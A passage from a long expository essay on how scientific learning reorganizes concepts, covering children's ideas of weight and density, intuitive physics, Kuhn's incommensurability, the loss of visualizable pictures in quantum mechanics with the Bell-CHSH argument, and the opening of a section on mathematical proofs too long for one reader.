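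These skills also add fewer new concepts than they seem to. Everyone has the concepts of a male chick and of cancer, and the experts have learned faster or more sensitive ways to apply them. Gist could still lead to a new concept. Brennan and colleagues suggest recording a radiologist's first impression separately and sending a mammogram to a second reader if it looked abnormal at a glance but normal on inspection. Doctors could then use the category "abnormal at first glance" to reason about risk, and could explain it to a patient in a sentence even if no one could say what the radiologist had seen.

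## How learning science reorganizes concepts

Chick sexers and radiologists mostly learn better ways to apply concepts that everyone has. Students of science often have to change the concepts themselves. The psychologist Andrew Shtulman (2014), in *Science v. Intuition*, contrasts the discovery of Neptune with the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Anyone who knew what a planet was could add Neptune to the known planets. But in ancient astronomy a planet was a light that wandered among the fixed stars, so the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. To accept that the Earth is a planet, people had to change what they meant by "planet". Psychologists call it conceptual change when learning reorganizes the concepts people use to state facts, and enrichment when it only adds a fact, as with Neptune.

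### One concept becomes two

Many children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the psychologist Susan Carey (2011) argues that these children don't have the adult concept of weight. Adults distinguish weight from density, which is weight divided by volume. A log weighs more than a nail, but the nail is denser, so the nail sinks and the log floats. The children have a single concept that covers both, which Carey calls degree of heaviness. It works well enough in everyday life, since a suitcase full of books is heavy in either sense. But a child who thinks this way can't find a rule for what sinks, because the heavier thing sometimes floats.

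Several other concepts have to change at the same time. Young children count something as real stuff if they can see or touch it, so solids, liquids and air seem to them very different kinds of thing. Adults class all three as matter, which has weight and takes up space. Each of these changes depends on the others. A child who thinks a crumb can weigh nothing can't use weight to measure how much matter there is, and a child who thinks air isn't matter has no reason to expect it to weigh anything.

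Carey's main evidence that these children are using a coherent alternative, rather than making unrelated mistakes, is that each child's answers agree across very different tasks. For example, how a child sorts things into matter and non-matter correlates with how she orders objects by weight and by density. The change is difficult, and a large proportion of secondary school students never make it. Adult scientists had a similar problem in the seventeenth century, when a group of experimenters in Florence studied a "degree of heat" that did not distinguish heat from temperature.

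### Symbols that come before their meaning

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept. To learn what "density" means, a person has to guess the meaning and test the guess, and Fodor thought she could make the right guess only if she already had the concept. He concluded, at least for a time, that people are born with all the concepts that single words express.

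Carey proposes that people can learn symbols first and their meaning later. She calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A two-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four" as she might recite "a, b, c, d". The words are placeholders, and she knows only their order. Over the next year or more, she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and "four", by matching each word to groups of that size. Finally she notices that each word stands for one more thing than the word before, and she extends this to the rest of the number words she can recite.

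Students can learn about density in a similar way. To a child who doesn't distinguish weight from density, the formula D = W/V means little more than "something equals something divided by something". The psychologist Carol Smith designed lessons that give the symbols a meaning. Students work with drawings of boxes that contain evenly spaced dots. The boxes stand for volume and the dots for weight, as in this invented example:

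| Object | Boxes (volume) | Dots in each box (density) | Dots in total (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 10 |

A is heavier, but B is denser. A will float in a liquid that has three dots in each box, and B will sink. The lessons also try to get students to doubt their old concept. Students who say that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why 50 grains weigh something, and they use a very sensitive balance to weigh a fingerprint.

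According to Carey, scientists also use placeholders, but they have to invent their own. The astronomer Johannes Kepler introduced the term *vis motrix* for whatever in the Sun moved the planets, and spent years working out what it might be by comparing it with light and magnetism.

In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), Carey responded to critics, some of whom doubted that children's concepts ever change so radically, while others thought such changes were more common than she did. The psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues had argued that a child who can count to ten has seen nothing to rule out a system in which the numbers start again after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. If the child never considers that possibility, she may already have had something close to the concept of number. This is a good objection to the claim that bootstrapping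 creates concepts from materials that did not contain them. It matters less for whether people can share a concept, because the child can now use numbers and couldn't before.

### Intuitive physics

Adults also have concepts of motion that differ from those of physicists. In a 1980 study by McCloskey, Caramazza and Green, university students drew the paths that moving objects would take. In one problem, a ball shoots out of a curved tube lying flat. The ball then travels in a straight line because nothing is pushing it sideways any more. Over half of the students had misconceptions about motion, including many who had taken physics courses. Many thought an object could keep curving without any force acting on it.

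The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* compared the students' beliefs with the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries something inside it that keeps it going and gradually runs out. In Newton's physics, an object needs nothing inside it to keep moving, and only a force can slow it down or change its direction.

*Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986) tested college students and children aged 4 to 12 on the tube problem. The preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the college students, while older children were more likely to draw a curve. So people don't simply have the belief that the path curves from birth and then lose some of it at school. Perhaps the older children had begun to look for general rules of motion and had found a wrong one.

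### Theories or pieces

Psychologists disagree about what a student has before conceptual change, and therefore about what has to change. Michelene Chi thinks the student has put a concept in the wrong broad category. For example, many people think of heat as a substance that a coat can produce or a wall can keep in, but heat is a process. This would explain why their mistakes about heat are similar, since all of them treat it as a substance. In an experiment, Chi and James Slotta found that students learned more from a text about electricity if they had first learned about the kind of process that electric current is. But other researchers have pointed out that physicists also often talk about energy or current as if it were a substance, so experts may learn when to use each category instead of abandoning one.

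Stella Vosniadou thinks that children interpret what adults tell them through a few basic assumptions, such as that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall down. In 1992 she and William Brewer asked 60 American schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth, and found that 49 of them each gave answers that fitted a single picture of it. Some thought people live on flat ground inside a hollow ball. Others believed in two Earths, a flat one under their feet and a round one in the sky. Vosniadou calls these synthetic models, because they combine the lesson that the Earth is round with the assumptions that seem to contradict it.

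Critics suspect that the questions produced some of these models. When Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki gave adults the same kind of task, many also produced answers that looked unscientific, apparently because the instructions confused them. Children also rarely pick a hollow Earth when they choose between ready-made pictures. Vosniadou replies that a child can recognize the correct picture without understanding it. Both points are reasonable, so it is hard to say how many children believe in a hollow Earth.

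Andrea diSessa thinks beginners have many small intuitions rather than anything as organized as a theory. Examples are that more effort brings more result, and that motion dies away by itself. A student uses whichever one a problem brings to mind. If he is right, answers should vary with details that don't matter to the physics, and some do. In another of Mary Kaiser's studies, people who thought a ball would curve as it left a tube often knew that water comes out of a curved hose in a straight line.

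The two sides have also tested children's ideas about force. Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou reported that nearly nine in ten of the Greek children they interviewed used the word "force" consistently. DiSessa and two colleagues repeated part of the study in the United States and found far less consistency. The difference might come from language, schooling or how the researchers scored the answers.

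The coherence of people's intuitive ideas probably varies with the topic. Children handle objects every day and can test their idea of heaviness against many related cases, while few people have to reconcile what they think about hoses with what they think about tubes. The best way to teach would then vary too. A coherent theory has to be replaced, but a student who already has useful intuitions may only need to learn when to apply them.

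### Measuring the change

The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test that physics teachers use to measure conceptual change. It asks about motion in ordinary language, and many of its wrong answers are common-sense beliefs, so students can't do well just by putting numbers into formulas. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected scores on this test or an earlier version of it from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. He compared the courses by their normalized gain:

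g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the class's average percentage scores before and after the course. A class that goes from 40 to 55 per cent has gained 15 points out of a possible 60, so g is 0.25. A class that goes from 80 to 85 per cent also has a g of 0.25, because it has gained 5 points out of a possible 20.

According to the University at Buffalo's *Evidence of Active Learning's Effectiveness*, students achieved an average of 23% of the possible improvement in traditional physics courses and 48% in courses with active participation. Instructors sent in their own results, so the survey probably overrepresents successful courses. Even so, students in the active courses missed about half of the possible improvement on average. A term of physics is evidently not long enough for most people to replace their intuitive ideas about force.

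More advanced students also see different similarities between problems. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups averaged between eight and nine piles. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs together, and seven grouped two about blocks on a slope. The doctoral students grouped problems by the law needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems had no objects in common. They also took longer at first, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

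In a follow-up, Chi and her colleagues wrote problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two were identical except for the final question. One beginner's "Conservation of Energy" pile contained two problems that mentioned energy but required conservation of momentum. A fourth-year student was between beginner and expert. He grouped problems by law, but split the force problems into several piles according to the objects in them.

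These samples are small, and the gap between the groups may be less sharp than the results suggest. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to three classes and, in contrast to Chi and colleagues, found a much wider range of skill among beginners. But the experts' categories are different and easy to state. Beginners can't see that a spring problem and a falling-ball problem are alike until they have learned about the conservation of energy, which a teacher can explain.

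### Incommensurability

Carey borrowed the idea that children and adults have incommensurable concepts from the history of science. Two theories are incommensurable if there is no shared set of concepts into which both can be translated without loss. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, made the idea famous in 1962. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Scientific terms get much of their meaning from one another and from the examples that students learn them with. A physics teacher can't explain Newton's "force" without "mass", or "mass" without "force".
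2. A scientific revolution changes several linked terms at once, and with them the way scientists sort things into kinds, as happened with "planet".
3. There is no neutral language of pure observation in which scientists could restate both theories, because their training affects how they describe what they see.
4. Some claims of the old theory therefore have no exact equivalent in the new one.

A person can understand a language without being able to translate every sentence of it. The four steps are about translation, so they don't imply that people on opposite sides of a scientific revolution can't understand each other at all. Some readers took Kuhn to mean this when he wrote that scientists work in a different world after a revolution.

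The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that even translation is less of a problem than Kuhn thought. His example was phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things give off. Joseph Priestley made a gas in which candles burned brightly and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. Kitcher says Priestley was talking about oxygen when he described breathing this gas. But Priestley also used the term for whatever is left after phlogiston is removed from air, and then it referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. By separating these uses, a modern chemist can work out which of Priestley's claims were true.

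Kuhn replied in the 1980s that this is interpretation, not translation. Kitcher has to replace one expression with different modern ones in different places, so the reader can't see that it was a single idea for Priestley. But Kuhn agreed that a historian can learn the old vocabulary, much as a child learns a first language, and then teach it to others. He also called the problem local, because only a small group of linked terms resists translation and the two sides share most of the rest.

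After this reply, little disagreement remains about whether people can understand the old theory. People can learn a concept even if they can't translate it exactly. A chemist can learn both vocabularies, even if she can't merge them into one. Carey's readers do something similar. No adult word means the same as "degree of heaviness", so she gives a rough description and then a series of children's answers, and readers gradually build a concept that would lead them to answer the same way. This is harder than looking up a word in a dictionary, but a patient reader can do it in an afternoon.

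### The old concepts survive

If learning science replaced one set of concepts with another, a trained person might have to relearn common sense as a historian relearns phlogiston. In fact, the old ideas seem to stay. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements about ten areas of science as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. For half the statements, science and intuition give the same answer, as with "The moon revolves around the Earth". For the other half, they conflict. Here are the results for six of the areas:

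| Area | A true statement that conflicts with intuition | Correct when they agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 1/13 is greater than 1/30 | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Matter | Air is composed of matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Heat | Pressure produces heat | 85% | 61% | 0.56 s |
| Astronomy | The Earth revolves around the sun | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
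| Evolution | Humans are descended from sea-dwelling creatures | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | A moving bullet loses height | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |

Students were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten areas and significantly slower in eight. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so many of them had probably never learned the science of evolution or mechanics, and their mistakes there can't show that an old idea survived learning. Delays on correct answers are better evidence, and when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, students were still significantly slower in nine areas. A larger version of the study, with 150 students, appeared in 2012. It concluded that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" first intuitions, as quoted in Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction*.

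People may hesitate over "Coral is alive" because coral is a less typical living thing than a fish, not because they once believed it was dead. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) describes an experiment that is harder to explain this way. Adults had to say which of two balls, one wooden and one lead, was more likely to float. They took longer when the wooden ball was larger than the lead one. The materials were equally familiar whichever ball was larger, so the childhood idea that big things sink still seems to have been slowing them down.

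Even professional scientists sometimes accept false explanations that give nature a purpose, such as "the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light", especially when rushed. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked eighty physical scientists to judge whether such explanations were true. The half who had only about three seconds for each one accepted more false explanations than those who could take their time. *The Psychologist* reports that humanities academics, whom the researchers tested later, did no worse than the scientists. General education may therefore do as much as training in physics to make people reject such explanations.

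Shtulman and Young list similar results in algebra, geometry and chemistry, and a study in which science professors were slower on conflicting statements across ten areas. They see a weakness in this research, because many of the scientists were answering questions outside their own fields. A physicist who works on string theory may think about ozone no more often than anyone else. Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington ran the study of science professors. They also compared 104 younger adults with 48 older ones (average age 65) and found that the conflict persists for more than four decades after people learn the science.

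Shtulman and Young then tried to remove the conflict by giving 138 undergraduates a tutorial that explained the science and corrected common misconceptions. The students became more accurate on conflicting statements but no faster. If the tutorial had got rid of the old idea, or helped students avoid thinking of it, they should have sped up. They seem to have become better at choosing the scientific answer while the intuitive one still came to mind. One tutorial is little practice, though, so years of daily use might still remove the delay.

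Other evidence comes from people with Alzheimer's disease, which impairs the ability to suppress a first response. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite a study in which patients accepted explanations like "rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink", while healthy people of the same age did not. The patients may also have lost some of their scientific knowledge, but they retained the kind of explanation that young children prefer.

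These results are evidence against the view that conceptual change erases earlier ideas. They don't show that a whole childhood theory survives, because a few of the small intuitions diSessa describes could produce the same delays.

### Using both

A trained person can therefore use both everyday and scientific concepts. An astronomer enjoys a sunset without thinking that the Sun is moving round the Earth, and a physicist asks someone to shut the door to keep the cold out. Both know what people mean by these expressions and could explain why they are literally wrong. Because they have both concepts, they can tell a layperson where the two differ, which is usually the most helpful thing to say.

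But people can keep an intuition without being able to describe it. The adults who hesitated over the wooden ball probably couldn't have said why, and Carey's readers were once children but still need her help to understand degree of heaviness. A physics teacher may have forgotten what it was like to believe that a thrown ball carries a force inside it. She can recover the idea by listening to students' mistakes, as researchers have done.

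The physicist can understand "keep the cold out" at once, but her listener can't understand her account of heat until he has learned some of its concepts. Carey's work suggests he can start with words and formulas that mean little to him and gradually learn to use them. This process may take an afternoon for density and several years for quantum theory.

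## Quantum mechanics and the loss of pictures

A student who learns about density replaces one picture of matter with another, but a student of quantum theory has to manage without the usual kind of picture. A theory is visualizable if people can picture what it describes as things with definite properties in ordinary space and time, like balls on a table or ripples on a pond. Most of classical physics, which grew out of Newton's work, is visualizable, but quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms and light behave, is not. Physicists lost this kind of picture in stages between 1913 and 1927.

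### Bohr's orbits

Ernest Rutherford's experiments suggested that an atom is a tiny nucleus with electrons around it. Niels Bohr began *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913) with a problem in this model. According to classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus should constantly give off energy as light and spiral inwards, but real atoms keep a fixed size.

Bohr assumed that an electron can stay in certain orbits without giving off light. When it passes to an orbit with less energy, it emits light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by Planck's constant, h. This explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. Physicists had found that these frequencies follow a formula containing the number 3.29 × 10^15. Bohr calculated this number from h and the electron's mass and charge and got about 3.1 × 10^15, which agrees within the errors of the measurements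 he used.

The electron orbits in Bohr's model of the atom are easy to draw, but the model gives no picture of an electron moving from one orbit to another. Bohr acknowledged that ordinary mechanics applied to the orbits and not to the passage between them.

### Heisenberg's arrays

Twelve years later, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg dropped the orbits as well. In *On the quantum reinterpretation of kinematical and mechanical relationships*, Heisenberg (1925) objected that nobody seemed able to observe an electron's position inside an atom. He wanted a theory of only observable quantities, such as the frequency and brightness of the light an atom emits. Each frequency and brightness belongs to a pair of energy states, the one the atom leaves and the one it enters. So he replaced the electron's single position at each moment with a square array that had an entry for every pair of states.

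*Understanding Heisenberg's 'magical' paper of July 1925* (Aitchison, MacManus and Snyder, 2008) reconstructs how Heisenberg worked out how to multiply two arrays. If an atom drops from state 5 to state 3 and then to state 2, the frequencies of the two drops add up to the frequency of a direct drop from 5 to 2. To find the 5-to-2 entry of a product, Heisenberg therefore multiplied the 5-to-3 entry of one array by the 3-to-2 entry of the other. He did the same for every other intermediate state and added up the results.

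With this rule, the order of multiplication can matter. Here are two small arrays, P and Q:

| Array | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Q | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| P × Q | 0, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Q × P | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |

For example, the top right entry of P × Q combines the top row of P with the right column of Q: 0 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1. Reversing the order changes the sign of the whole result.

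This bothered Heisenberg, but his colleague Max Born recognized the arrays as matrices, which mathematicians already knew how to handle. Born and Pascual Jordan soon stated the central rule of the new theory, where x is position, p is momentum (mass times velocity), i is the square root of −1 and ħ is h divided by 2π:

xp − px = iħ

If x and p were ordinary numbers, the left side would be zero, so they can't both be ordinary numbers. But drawing a particle's path requires a number for its position and another for its velocity at every moment.

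The physicist Steven Weinberg, who won a Nobel Prize for work in quantum theory, wrote that he had tried several times to read Heisenberg's 1925 paper and never understood the reasons for its mathematical steps. He called it "pure magic". Aitchison and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Heisenberg leaving out most of his calculations. Weinberg had still learned the theory well by another route, so how hard a discoverer's reasoning is to follow is a poor measure of how hard the concept is to learn.

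### A wave in too many dimensions

Heisenberg's group in Göttingen admitted that the theory had no direct "geometrically visualizable interpretation", according to *Chasing Individuation* (2016). In a passage quoted in *The quantum and its interpretation*, Bohr wrote in December 1925 that physicists would at first regret this limit on visualization but would come to be thankful for the mathematics. But most physicists outside a small circle ignored the theory, which was so hard to use that even the hydrogen atom took an extremely complicated calculation.

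In 1926 the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger published a series of papers, *Quantization as an Eigenvalue Problem*, that described the electron as a wave. A drumhead can vibrate only in certain patterns, and the wave around a nucleus can similarly take only certain forms, each with its own energy. Physicists already knew how to work with waves, and they could now calculate the hydrogen frequencies fairly easily. Schrödinger also thought people needed a picture in space and time. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (De Haro and de Regt, 2018) quotes his view that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". Heisenberg wrote to the physicist Wolfgang Pauli that Schrödinger's claims about visualizability were rubbish.

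The two theories were mathematically equivalent, so no experiment could favour waves over arrays. Heisenberg-Gesellschaft's *The Development of Quantum Mechanics 1925–1927* credits Jordan and the British physicist Paul Dirac with completing the proof of equivalence in December 1926, after partial results by Schrödinger and others. The only remaining question was whether the waves gave a true picture.

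Pictures nearly work for a single electron, because its wave has a value at each point in ordinary space. But the wave for two electrons has a value for each pair of positions. Each position takes three numbers, so the wave is in a space of six dimensions. For n particles, the space has 3n dimensions.

Two separate waves in ordinary space can't replace the joint wave function of two particles. Suppose each particle may be in a left-hand or a right-hand box, and experimenters always find the two in different boxes, with each arrangement turning up half the time. Described separately, each particle would have only a 50 per cent chance of being found on the left. With nothing linking them, both would turn up in the same box half the time. Only a description of the pair as a whole can rule this out.

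The descriptions also grow very quickly as electrons are added. If ten points along each dimension are enough, the wave of one electron is a list of 1,000 numbers. The wave of the ten electrons in a water molecule would take 10^30 numbers.

Schrödinger had hoped that the square of the wave's size would show how the electron's charge was spread in space. In June 1926 Born proposed that the square gives the probability of finding the electron at each place, and most physicists adopted his reading. The fuzzy clouds in chemistry textbooks show these probabilities.

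### What counts as intuitive

German-speaking physicists argued about this loss of pictures using the word *anschaulich*, which comes from a verb meaning "to look at". *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, a study of a famous 1927 physics conference, explains that the word can mean "clear" or "intuitive" but suggests seeing more strongly than those English words do. Schrödinger had complained that Heisenberg's theory lacked this quality and was repulsively abstract.

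Heisenberg replied in 1927 with a paper on the *anschaulich* content of quantum theory. The word is hard to translate, and English versions of the paper are titled both *The Actual Content of Quantum Theoretical Kinematics and Mechanics* and *The Physical Content of Quantum Kinematics and Mechanics*. He began by redefining *anschaulich* understanding without mentioning pictures. He proposed that people understand a theory in this sense when they can see roughly what will happen in all simple experiments and have checked that the theory never contradicts itself. He pointed out that people can understand Einstein's idea of a space that is finite but has no edge, although it conflicts with everyday ideas about space.

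He then asked what "position" and "path" could mean for an electron. To see where an electron is, an experimenter needs light with a wavelength much shorter than the width of the atom, which is about 10^-8 centimetres. Light comes in packets, and shorter wavelengths have more energy per packet. At a tenth of the atom's width, one packet carries about 9,000 times the energy needed to free the electron from a hydrogen atom. The first observation would knock the electron out of the atom, so nobody could find a second point on its orbit. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is the more general claim that the uncertainties in an electron's position and momentum, multiplied together, come to about h.

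*Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019) doubts that Heisenberg's wider sense of *anschaulich* convinced his critics at the time. The story of the microscope also keeps more of the old picture than it seems to, because it suggests that the electron has an exact position and speed until the light disturbs it. In a note added in proof, Heisenberg reported Bohr's objection that the uncertainty does not come only from such sudden disturbances. But someone could still believe that particles have exact properties that are hidden from us.

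### Why the old picture can't come back

In 1964 the Northern Irish physicist John Bell proved that one kind of picture of the quantum world can never work, however long anyone practises with it. Physicists may still find another kind and get used to it, just as children come to accept that air weighs something. The easiest version of Bell's argument to test is the CHSH inequality of 1969, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt.

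A source sends out pairs of photons (particles of light), one to Alice and one to Bob, who are far apart. Each measures the photon's polarization, the direction in which its light vibrates, with a device that gives either +1 or −1. For every photon, Alice and Bob each randomly pick one of two angles for their own device. A and A′ are the results Alice would get at her two angles, and B and B′ are the results Bob would get at his.

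Suppose every photon carries its results for both angles from the start, and nothing Alice does can affect Bob's photon, or the reverse. For each pair of photons, work out:

S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are each +1 or −1. If they are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. Either way, S is +2 or −2 for every pair, so its average over many pairs can't be more than 2.

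Alice can use only one angle for each photon, so nobody can measure all of S on a single pair. But Alice and Bob can find the average of AB from the pairs on which they chose the angles for A and B, and do the same for the other three products. Because they choose at random, each group of pairs should be a fair sample of all the pairs.

In quantum theory, a source can produce pairs for which the average product is the cosine of twice the angle between the two devices. Such photons are entangled, which means that one description covers both and can't be split into a description of each. With suitable angles, the averages are:

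| Alice's angle | Bob's angle | Average product | How often they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (A) | 22.5° (B) | 0.71 | 85% |
| 0° (A) | −22.5° (B′) | 0.71 | 85% |
| 45° (A′) | 22.5° (B) | 0.71 | 85% |
| 45° (A′) | −22.5° (B′) | −0.71 | 15% |

Adding the first three averages and subtracting the last gives 2 times the square root of 2, or about 2.83.

The last column shows the conflict without algebra. B′ differs from A in 15 per cent of pairs, A from B in 15 per cent, and B from A′ in 15 per cent. If all four results existed in advance, B′ could differ from A′ only where at least one of these three differences also occurred, so in at most 45 per cent of pairs. In fact they differ in 85 per cent. Experimenters have tested this many times since the 1970s and found values above 2, as quantum theory predicts.

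Heisenberg's discovery about the order of multiplication is behind the higher number. If A, A′, B and B′ are arrays, then squaring S gives:

S² = 4 − (AA′ − A′A)(BB′ − B′B)

For ordinary numbers both brackets are zero, so S is at most 2. For arrays like these, each bracket can reach 2, so S² can reach 8 and S can reach 2.83. The arrays P and Q from earlier represent polarization measurements at 45° and 0°, which are Alice's two angles here.

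### What each view gives up

The limit of 2 depends on several assumptions, and anyone who accepts the experiments has to give up at least one of them:

| Assumption | Meaning in this experiment | View that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | Alice's choice of angle can't affect Bob's result | Bohmian mechanics |
| Single outcomes | Each measurement has just one result | Many-worlds |
| Independent choices | The choice of angles has no connection with what the photons carry | Superdeterminism |
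| Values in advance | Each photon has a result for both angles before anyone measures it | Copenhagen and related views |

Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, comes closest to the old picture. Particles always have exact positions, and a wave guides them along definite paths. But a measurement on one particle can instantly affect how a distant one moves. Alice and Bob can't use this to send messages, because Bob's own results are half +1 and half −1 whatever Alice does. People can picture the particles, but the guiding wave is still in a space of 3n dimensions, which they can't picture.

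Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds view in 1957. In this view, the wave is real and never collapses to a single result. When Alice measures a photon, the world branches, and she sees +1 in one branch and −1 in the other. No influence has to travel to Bob. Each branch looks like the ordinary world, so this view also keeps a kind of picture, but the whole is a wave in an enormous number of dimensions.

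Superdeterminism gives up the assumption that the choice of angles is independent of the photons. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) examines whether this makes the results easier to understand. A common objection is that superdeterminism would undermine experiments in general. If a drug trial worked this way, the coin tosses that assigned patients to the drug might be correlated with how healthy the patients already were.

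On the Copenhagen view, there are no results until someone makes a measurement. But denying that results exist beforehand may not be enough to save locality. If each photon's result arose by chance at its device, with no influence from the other side, the same results could have been listed from the start, so S still couldn't average more than 2. Physicists still argue about what else the Copenhagen view has to give up.

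### Understanding without pictures

In a 1964 lecture, the American physicist Richard Feynman said he could safely claim that nobody understands quantum mechanics. He also advised his audience not to try to understand it in terms of some model, so he seems to have meant the kind of understanding Schrödinger wanted.

De Haro and de Regt treat understanding as a skill instead. In their account, a theory is intelligible to scientists who "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculations, which is close to Heisenberg's 1927 definition. They think visualization is a common and useful tool for acquiring this skill, but that other tools can also work. They also accept that a theory may be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another, as Heisenberg's was at first.

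A physics student can apply this skill to Bohr's original problem, using the uncertainty principle to explain why an atom doesn't collapse without picturing an orbit or solving any equation exactly. Squeezing an electron into half the space roughly doubles its momentum, which quadruples its energy of motion, while the energy released by bringing it closer to the nucleus only doubles. Below a certain size, squeezing the atom further therefore takes more energy than it releases. A rough calculation gives a radius of about 0.5 × 10^-8 centimetres, which matches Bohr's smallest orbit.

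Diagrams can help even when they are not pictures of anything. In 1948 Feynman introduced simple drawings of lines that meet at points, which help physicists keep track of the terms in long calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons. As De Haro and de Regt explain, the lines don't show the paths of particles. The drawings confused physicists at first, and they learned to use them mostly by working with people who already could, but some years later everyone in the field had adopted them.

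*In our mind's eye* (2023) claims that quantum theory deals with something "beyond thought", a much stronger view than Feynman's. This seems to confuse thinking with picturing. People can think about a wave in six dimensions by writing down six coordinates, much as they can work out distances in five dimensions. Bohm and Everett each described a world that would produce the quantum results, and readers can follow both descriptions.

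De Haro and de Regt's account has a weakness too. If being able to use a theory is enough to understand it, someone could fully understand quantum mechanics without any idea of what it describes. Schrödinger would have said that such a person was only skilled at calculation, and many people would agree. The student who explains the size of the atom knows why atoms don't collapse but may have no view on what an electron is between measurements.

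### What physicists believe

In 2025 the journal Nature asked physicists what they think quantum mechanics describes. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's article, gives the shares who favoured each of the main interpretations:

| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Properties are not fixed until someone measures them | 36% |
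| Epistemic | The theory describes information, not reality itself | 17% |
| Many-worlds | Every result happens, each in its own branch | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | A wave guides particles that have exact positions | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wave sometimes shrinks to a single result by itself | 4% |

Only 24 per cent thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while others considered it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances. Physicists also disagreed about the wave. Thirty-six per cent said it represents something real, 47 per cent said it is a useful tool, and 8 per cent said it describes subjective beliefs about results.

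Nature also asked about an experiment in which electrons pass through a screen with two slits and build up a wave-like pattern on the other side. Of the respondents, 31 per cent agreed that an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 14 per cent disagreed and 48 per cent called the question meaningless.

Nature e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers and received just over 1,100 responses, including some from people at a conference. Those who replied may care more about the subject than most physicists do, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the disagreement goes back to at least 2011, since MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes widely divided answers from 33 people at a specialist conference that year. It doesn't seem to be fading among younger physicists either. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem,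 measured* (2025) reports a range of views at every career stage in the Nature survey.

Some of the disagreement may come from lack of interest. People who favoured the same interpretation often answered the follow-up questions differently, which the physicist Renato Renner took as a sign that many researchers use the theory without engaging deeply with what it means. But specialists disagree too. Among respondents who had worked on the foundations or philosophy of the theory, only 20 per cent chose Copenhagen, and the rest didn't agree on a single alternative.

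### Learnable, but statable only in part

Quantum mechanics is clearly learnable, since thousands of students learn to use it every year through its mathematics. It is harder to say whether it is statable. Physicists can write down its rules more exactly than anyone could define "chair", and a newcomer who follows them will get the right answers, but physicists can't agree on what the rules describe. They can explain each interpretation clearly, including the ones they reject, so their difficulty differs from a chick sexer's trouble in finding words. They have no accepted way to choose between the interpretations.

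One person can also survey the basic theory. The whole CHSH argument takes about a page, and a patient reader can check every step. But the wave of a single water molecule takes 10^30 numbers to describe, more than anyone could read, so chemists work with approximations that leave out most of the detail.

So a concept can be impossible to visualize and still be human-recognizable. Quantum mechanics may be an unusually favourable example, though, because physicists adopted it partly for its ease of use. They neglected Heisenberg's version while few could work with it, and took up the theory widely once Schrödinger gave them equations that suited their skills. An equally predictive theory that nobody but its discoverer could learn to use would probably never have reached a textbook.

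## Mathematics that specialists cannot share

However, mathematicians have accepted some results that hardly any of them can follow, even though a proof should set out every step from the assumptions to the conclusion. A proof may be too long for anyone to read, or people may have to rely on a machine to check it. Worse, other experts may read the whole argument and still not see why it works. A mathematician who uses any of these results is taking someone's word that it is correct, but the reason and the remedy differ from case to case.

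### Too long for one reader

Mathematicians describe symmetry with groups. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Some groups break down into smaller ones, much as 12 breaks down into 2 × 2 × 3, and those that don't are called simple. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the finite ones, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

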